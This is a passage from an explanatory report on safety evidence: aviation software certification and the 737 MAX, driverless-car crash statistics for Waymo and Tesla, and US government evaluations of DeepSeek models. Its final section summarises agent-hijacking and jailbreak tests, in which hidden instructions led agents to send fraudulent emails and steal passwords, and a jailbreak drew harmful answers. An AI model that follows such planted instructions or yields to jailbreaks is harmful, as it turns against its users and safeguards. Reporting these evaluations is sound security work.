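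These arguments show that nobody can establish such a low failure rate before the software enters service, not that aircraft software is unreliable. Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators must either accept a much less demanding requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to hold hardware to a numerical target and exempt software. They suggested designing systems so that no program has to be that reliable. The British nuclear industry's guidelines, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor needed other protection as well. Aviation kept its target and relied on good practice for software.

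### Stable designs, service records and accident investigation

For most modern airliners, the service record is consistent with the calculations. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer tries to explain how regulators can be right about something they cannot test. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so they eventually build up enough flight hours to check even very low failure rates.

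Downer argues that regulators judge an airliner's reliability by how earlier aircraft have performed, although their paperwork suggests that they deduce it from tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes in the new aircraft will do no harm, then assume that it will be about as reliable as the earlier ones. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly. For example, fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail, promised large savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades.

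On this account, airliners became so reliable because investigators studied accidents and near misses closely and manufacturers corrected the faults they found. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, engineers learned that stress cracks had formed at the corners of the windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliner windows have had rounded corners ever since. Accidents have also exposed software faults. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight computers mishandled a particular pattern of false sensor readings. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours. No realistic amount of testing would have been likely to reveal the problem, but it eventually occurred in a large fleet, and Airbus changed the software.

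Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, a supersonic airliner whose design differed almost entirely from its predecessors. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to certify it. One crash is too little evidence for this, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one crash in 2 million flights to one in 9,000. Concorde's record does show that a small fleet cannot confirm a very low crash rate.

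The general explanation is more convincing because the service record, unlike the tests, can support the target. The tests and standards may still contribute a lot. Every large airliner in the record went through them, so there is no fleet built without them for comparison.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service since 1968, so it should have been easy to judge from experience. But its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

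The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from one sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. Boeing classified this failure as "major" in normal flight because it expected the pilots to deal with it. They could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the motor that moved the tail, as they would for a similar fault on older 737s. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within a few seconds.

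Because Boeing had classified the failure as major, it could rely on a single sensor and did not have to analyse in detail how faults might combine. If it had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the classification.

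On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly set off MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed, killing 157 people.

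Two catastrophes in such a short time far exceed the target rate. The fleet had 387 aircraft at the time of the second crash, and the first aircraft had entered service 22 months earlier. Even if all of them had flown 12 hours a day for the whole period, they would have logged only about 3 million hours, which gives a rate more than 600 times the limit. Boeing misjudged how serious the false activations would be, but they were probably rare enough for a major failure. The limit for that class is ten in a million hours, and investigators knew of three in a fleet that had probably flown at least a million.

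### What the inquiries found

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots by moving the tail in a simulator as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause that movement. In both crashes, the false reading also shook one pilot's control column to warn of a stall and produced conflicting speed and altitude indications. The test pilots had faced one clear problem, so the test left out an important difficulty for the crews, who had to work out which of several alarms to believe.

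Boeing also had evidence that its assumption could fail. In September 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so most crews did not know it existed.

The FAA could have challenged the classification, but it had delegated much of the review. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing's staff approved much of the work on MCAS. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Downer argued that such delegation is hard to avoid because regulators can only judge so much of a complex technology for themselves, so they judge the people who do the work instead. This works only if employees can speak freely and the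 company tells the regulator what it knows. In a 2016 survey cited by the House committee, 39% of the authorised Boeing employees who responded reported potential undue pressure.

A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the system's expanded role.

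Indonesian investigators criticised the repair of the sensor, the airline's maintenance and the Lion Air crew's communication, as well as Boeing and the FAA. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed with Ethiopia that MCAS contributed to the second crash, but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if that is true, it does not necessarily justify the classification, because a manufacturer that relies on pilots to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe has to show that ordinary crews will manage it in the conditions they are likely to face.

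### How foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA

On 11 March 2019, the day after the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft. The FAA said that it remained airworthy, and a day later said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". EASA grounded it that same day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. At first the regulators had little evidence about the cause of the second crash, and they disagreed over whether the aircraft should keep flying until there was evidence of a common fault, as the FAA held, or be grounded until there was evidence that it was safe.

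EASA had accepted the FAA's original findings on MCAS. In September 2019 it announced that it would approve the design changes itself, delegating nothing to the FAA, and would also review other flight controls. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time they show a steep angle, and cannot overpower the pilot. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 and added some conditions, including a procedure for silencing a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

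### Which assumptions learned components break

Manufacturers now want to use machine learning for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image. A neural network that does this contains millions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the network gives the right answers on a set of example images. Nobody can explain the weights, but the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, points out that conventional methods assume "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design".

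Under DO-178C, a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, but cannot do this for an individual weight in a neural network. Engineers can require the network to find the runway, but they cannot break this down into precise rules about pixels. If they could, they would not need machine learning. Training images take the place of these rules, so if they include no snow-covered runways, the network may fail in snow, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not notice the gap.

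Testers learn little about a neural network by measuring code coverage. The program that runs the network mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different numbers. One image may execute every statement, and a few more may satisfy the Level A rule because the code contains few decisions. The testers would then have full coverage but know almost nothing about how the network performs in fog.

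Certification also assumes that the software stays the same. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour its developer controls, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. A network with frozen weights is easier to certify because it does not change between flights. But retraining it may change most of the weights at once, so developers cannot retest only the part they meant to improve. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, adds that these systems may be sensitive to changes in the data or conditions of use.

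EASA's main answer is "learning assurance", which requires developers to show that their data are complete and representative, and that the network performs adequately on data it was not trained on. EASA called this last requirement the main challenge in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021). The requirement brings back the statistical problem that DO-178C had set aside. If a network finds the runway on 3,000 independent test approaches without a miss, the testers have shown only that its miss rate is below one in 1,000, not that it is below one in a billion. Using thousands of video frames from each approach would add little evidence, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same.

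A designer could still use such a network if something else prevented its errors from causing an accident. A conventional program might compare the network's answer with satellite navigation, or the pilot might check it. The 737 MAX accidents showed the risk of assuming that the pilot will. EASA now says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

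### The proposed rules in late 2026

The FAA and EASA have not finished writing general rules for certifying learned components, and the industry has not finished its main standard. EASA has gone furthest towards binding rules. It sorts AI systems into levels by autonomy. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention.

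In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI systems that assist people or work with them, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the organisations in the group that helped develop them. The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA still had to respond to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

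EASA's guidance is moving ahead of its rules. In June 2026 it published a draft (EASA, 2026) that covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers are often less ambitious. One finalist in EASA's September competition was a cockpit system that organises information and compares options for the crew. Its maker told pilots that they would still make the decisions.

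In its roadmap, which is not a binding rule, the FAA plans to use existing requirements wherever they are adequate, begin with lower-risk applications and adapt its methods as it gains experience. Meanwhile, designers must develop their own methods and agree on them with the agency, which the FAA acknowledges is a barrier to bringing products to market. Aviation already uses machine learning in a limited way. According to the FAA, the newest collision-avoidance standard uses risk models developed with it.

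The counterpart to DO-178C for machine-learning components is still being written. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write it in 2019. In August 2025, slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material on worked examples and reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Once the standard is published, regulators will still have to decide whether to accept it as a way of complying with their rules.

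### Shared standards or a long record

Supporters of shared standards can argue that certification settles in advance much of what other disputes leave open. A manufacturer cannot test an aircraft and then choose a definition of failure that suits it, as governments tried to do with "hazardous" duds. The severity classes and targets were broadly the same in the United States and Europe, and they stayed in place after the 737 MAX crashes. Inquiries mostly found fault with how Boeing and the FAA had classified one failure and checked one assumption about pilots. EASA could repeat the review because it had its own engineers, could legally refuse approval and understood the same kinds of evidence. The two regulators eventually approved nearly the same aircraft.

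But those standards had not prevented the original mistake, and foreign regulators found them persuasive only while they trusted the FAA. After losing that trust, the regulators wanted to see the evidence themselves. Downer's work also suggests that the one-in-a-billion figure is believable because similar aircraft have flown for decades, and that tests and calculations alone would not be enough. The record of those aircraft also depends on continued good work in the factory. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called it an anomaly with "ominous implications" because a simple, preventable error had caused it.

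The second view better explains why people believe the number, while the first explains how regulators could find and correct a mistake without inventing a new test. A standard for learned components could give manufacturers and regulators common definitions and duties fairly soon, but it cannot provide a service record. The FAA's plan to start with lower-risk uses would begin to build that record. Frequent retraining would make this harder, because regulators would have to decide how much the hours flown with the old weights count as evidence about the new ones.

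## Whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. In September 2026 it said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and called the data "unequivocal". Tesla says that cars using its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which a human driver must supervise, have several times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It also says its unsupervised taxis have had no "notable" incidents. Aviation authorities certify airliners before the public uses them, but no federal agency does this for how well these systems drive, so the companies and their critics argue mainly about crash records.

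Claims that driverless cars crash less than human drivers compare the two groups' crashes per mile. The companies' cars record every mile and even minor bumps. Human crash counts come mostly from police reports, which leave out many minor accidents, and human mileage comes from traffic estimates. Critics can therefore accept a company's crash count but reject its conclusion because they dispute the human crash rate.

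### RAND's mileage calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, the figure given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to travel that far. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

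Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Earlier in the year it had reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it had probably passed 350 million by early December.

That does not show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, because RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with three, to about 710 million. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, and had only about three crashes in that combined category by June. It says it has not driven far enough to compare fatality rates. The required distance also depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, about 224 million miles without a death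 would be enough.

Paddock's warning about 10 million miles was too pessimistic for injuries. Road accidents in the United States injured about 70 people for every one they killed in 2013, according to federal figures quoted by Fortune, so a large difference in injuries can be detected after far fewer miles than one in deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

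### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's latest comparison covers those 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes that other drivers caused. The counts below are calculated from the rates and reductions Waymo published, and the 95% intervals treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
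|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's researchers estimated the human rates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The human rate varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

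Waymo also corrected for crashes that people never report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes do not reach police records. Including these crashes raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Waymo did not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

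Neither the correction nor the choice of city explains the result. Without the correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. Waymo's overall rate, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is about a third of the rate in Phoenix, the lowest human rate of the five cities.

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. These front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and in some of them another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

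### Checks and criticisms of Waymo's figures

The insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with just those driving recent models, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, which largely answers the objection that its cars do well because they are new. But Waymo took part in the study, so the study is not independent of the company.

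*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data from any company. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but the method cannot show that driverless cars crash less. A fleet could have a small share of intersection crashes only because it had many crashes of other types.

Waymo publishes its miles by area and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, so outside researchers can repeat its calculation with a different baseline.

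Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped. Waymo acknowledges that its comparison includes little or no snow and does not adjust for the time of day. The comparison also pools many versions of the software, so a fault in a new version would hardly change the average at first.

Another objection is that the human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. For a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, the average driver is a sensible baseline if the taxis replace average driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver would want a stricter baseline. Waymo says it cannot calculate comparable crash rates for unimpaired drivers or taxi drivers, because nobody has good enough figures for how far these groups drive.

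Crash rates also leave out some failures. For example, a car that stops in front of an ambulance may harm a patient without hitting anything. In a June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked regulators to collect reports of driverless cars that block emergency vehicles, stop without warning or break traffic laws (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They cited a news report that five Waymos had blocked emergency crews during a shooting.

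These are good reasons not to apply Waymo's percentages to snowy cities or freeways, or to treat them as a complete measure of safety. But they probably cannot reverse the result for injuries in the five cities, because that would require the human rate to be overstated more than fivefold. "Unequivocal" is still too strong for the claim that at least 841 people avoided injury, because that number is calculated as if the human rate were exact, and Waymo says on its methodology page that no perfect comparison exists.

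### How the baseline can reverse a result

Suppose an invented driverless fleet covers 10 million miles and has 65 collisions, 25 of which lead to a police report. Nationally, according to figures Waymo cites for 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the same crashes amounted to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst could reach any of three results:

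| Fleet's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (all collisions) | 3.3 (vehicles in police-reported crashes) | About twice as bad |
| 2.5 (police-reported collisions) | 1.9 (police-reported crashes) | 32% worse |
| 2.5 (police-reported collisions) | 3.3 (vehicles in police-reported crashes) | 24% better |

The comparison of 6.5 with 3.3 is unfair because it counts every scrape by the fleet but only the more serious human crashes. The comparison of 2.5 with 1.9 uses police reports for both numbers, but it understates how often human drivers crash because it counts a collision between two of them as one crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet car that drives 100 miles and hits someone outside the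 fleet has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles.

Comparing 2.5 with 3.3 avoids both mistakes but does not show that the fleet was safer. With only 25 crashes, the fleet's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.7 per million miles. An analyst would also need to know whether the fleet drove on streets where people crash more or less often than the national average.

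### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but a person supervises nearly all of them. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Tesla reported in February 2026 that there had been 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tightener. Tesla has claimed at different times that cars using FSD have seven times and nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

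The senators' letter, which drew on a Reuters investigation, listed several ways Tesla's method could overstate the software's safety. Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many milder accidents, even though federal figures for airbag crashes were available. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features. And it relied on data that cars transmit automatically, although a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

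A better baseline is the same company's cars with people driving them, which Tesla uses in Tesla's *Article 39* safety dashboard. Its figures for North America in 2025, as reported by EVWire, show smaller but still substantial reductions in major collisions with FSD:

| Road type | Reduction compared with manually driven Teslas |
|---|---|
| Highways | 45% |
| Main urban and suburban roads (arterials) | 69% |
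| Other urban roads | 50% |
| Local streets | 40% |

"Seven times fewer" would mean a reduction of 86%. The largest reduction in the table is about threefold, and the smallest is less than twofold. Much of the advantage in Tesla's claim may therefore come from comparing Teslas with other cars.

Separating road types also matters because crashes are more common per mile in cities. If an analyst combines all the miles, a system that people use mostly on highways will look safer than it is, and a system whose use shifts toward cities can look as if it is becoming less safe. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in under a year. That shift could explain part of the worsening the article finds in Tesla's crash rate.

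Even with a perfect baseline, Tesla's figures would measure how well FSD and a human drive together, because a mistake that the driver corrects in time doesn't appear as a crash. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they may avoid using it in difficult conditions. A low crash rate can justify using FSD with a driver who pays attention, but it is little evidence of how FSD would perform without one.

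The two sides also disagree about when to attribute a crash to the software. Tesla includes any collision within five seconds of FSD being active. It explains, in a passage quoted in All Global News' *Tesla Safety Report*, that this captures cases in which the driver or the system disengages just before impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about who is in control. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous position and crashes ten seconds later, only NHTSA's rule connects the crash with the software. The longer window will also include some crashes that the driver alone caused. Publishing both counts would show how much the choice of window affects the total.

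Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, went further in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concluding that Tesla's claims had so many holes that "we can conclude nothing useful". That is a fair criticism of the headline multiples, but the comparison with manually driven Teslas does provide some evidence that supervised FSD reduces collisions, though it doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to the software.

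### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars to monitor safety. It had reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles.

EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared this rate with three human baselines. It was about 3.5 times the estimated human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes minor collisions people do not report. It was four times Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and almost nine times a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. The last baseline is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, so the ninefold figure probably contains both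 mistakes from the invented example.

The lowest multiple of the human crash rate is the fairest comparison, and it is still unfavorable to Tesla. If the mileage estimate is right, 14 crashes imply at 95% confidence a true rate of at least one per 105,000 miles, almost twice the estimated rate for human drivers. The human estimate is the weak point, because nobody knows how often people bump into things at walking pace and drive on.

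Tesla had withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell how serious they were. In May 2026 it removed the redactions from its reports on all 17 robotaxi crashes up to March, Electrek reported. The cars' average speed was 5.9 miles an hour, and in several cases another vehicle had hit a stationary Tesla, according to EVWire. None of the crashes caused major injuries. Most of the withheld details therefore favoured Tesla. However, remote operators were driving in two of the crashes, and one of them drove up a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

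By July, Tesla was running some taxis without a monitor. Its head of AI told investors that these taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla decides which incidents count as notable. Even if the term means injury crashes, the distance is too short to prove much. At the human rate Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, with a 29% chance of having none.

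*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that Tesla's newest taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Four happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, while both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with test drivers, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Whether eight crashes is a good record depends on how far the cars drove, since it would be poor over 100,000 miles but excellent over 10 million.

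### Crash reports without miles

The public knows about most of these crashes because of an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. It applies to 106 companies, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out its current terms. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was active at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The order's broad definition of a crash includes any impact that allegedly causes damage or injury. In September 2026, a Tesla taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole and a passenger said they had sought medical care. Based on the federal data, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with hospitalisation.

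NHTSA narrowed the order in April 2025, with effect from June of that year. The changes differ for cars that drive themselves and for systems such as FSD (Supervised) that assist a driver:

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
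| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | Report within five days for self-driving cars, no duty for driver assistance |
| Other damage, self-driving cars only | Report every crash monthly | Report monthly if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car did the hitting |

Under the reporting rules that changed in June 2025, a self-driving car that someone else bumps in traffic may no longer appear in the data. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency wanted to reduce paperwork and concentrate on the reports that had been most useful in its investigations. That is reasonable for finding defects, but a later fall in reported crashes may only reflect the new rules.

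Companies may still withhold from the public the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigns for car buyers, objected that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. Tesla was open about its robotaxis but not about FSD in private cars. In June the senators complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted such details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further deaths for which the federal records were still redacted.

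Consumer Reports also pointed out that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from social media two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month afterwards. NHTSA replied that companies must already report a crash regardless of how they learn of it. But crashes that a company never hears about still go unreported, so a company that monitors its cars closely reports more crashes than one that does not.

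The order has never required companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Several groups asked NHTSA to add this requirement in 2026, but the agency kept the order as it was. NHTSA said the order was an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency could ask for mileage during an investigation.

An early-warning system can work without mileage, since one crash may reveal a fault. But companies use crash rates to argue that the public should trust their cars, and nobody can calculate those rates from the federal data without mileage. According to Motorhead, federal reports of Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbags deployed rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. If people drove three times as many miles with the software, the crash rate fell. Outsiders have to rely on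 Tesla for the mileage, and Tesla chooses when to publish it and how to break it down. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and could choose to stop.

Total miles would not be enough either, because a company could lower its overall crash rate by driving more on quiet roads. The senators therefore also asked for road types and operating conditions. A bill that Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in January would require companies to report miles and unplanned stops. A rival proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace NHTSA's order with a national database and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In testimony to Congress on a draft of that bill, Brooks (2026) objected that it would require less crash reporting than the existing order and let manufacturers hide the details.

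## US government tests of DeepSeek's models

Outsiders can download and test the AI models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whereas they cannot calculate Tesla's crash rates without figures that only Tesla has. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's own test results put the model about level with American models that were two months old. A week later, a US government testing centre that had used mostly different tests said V4 was about eight months behind.

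The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards institute. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

### Capability and security in the 2025 report

CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was small in general knowledge but large in hacking. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 89.0% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On the hacking test Cybench, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

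Besides these capability results, the report includes security tests of whether a model dependably keeps to its instructions when someone tries to subvert it. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, the user words a harmful request to get round the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

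The jailbreak gap is too large to depend much on scoring details. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret because NIST's summary gives only the ratio, and "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. CAISI ran downloaded models instead of using DeepSeek's online service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. The results therefore apply to a company that hosts the model itself, but may not apply to DeepSeek's service, which might have extra filters.

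CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The US and Chinese governments might not agree on what counts as a failure here, since a Chinese official could consider the same answers correct. The rate can also depend on the language. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

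Other Chinese models have done better on security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks step by step. The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included no security tests, so the figures of 12 times and 94% describe only models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

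### Where the scores for V4 agree

DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 ...", according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of the company's data, not a claim by DeepSeek. The two sides' stated conclusions are therefore closer than the figures of two and eight months suggest.

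CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks. The table compares it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model about two months old, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 97% | 92% | 100% |
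| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

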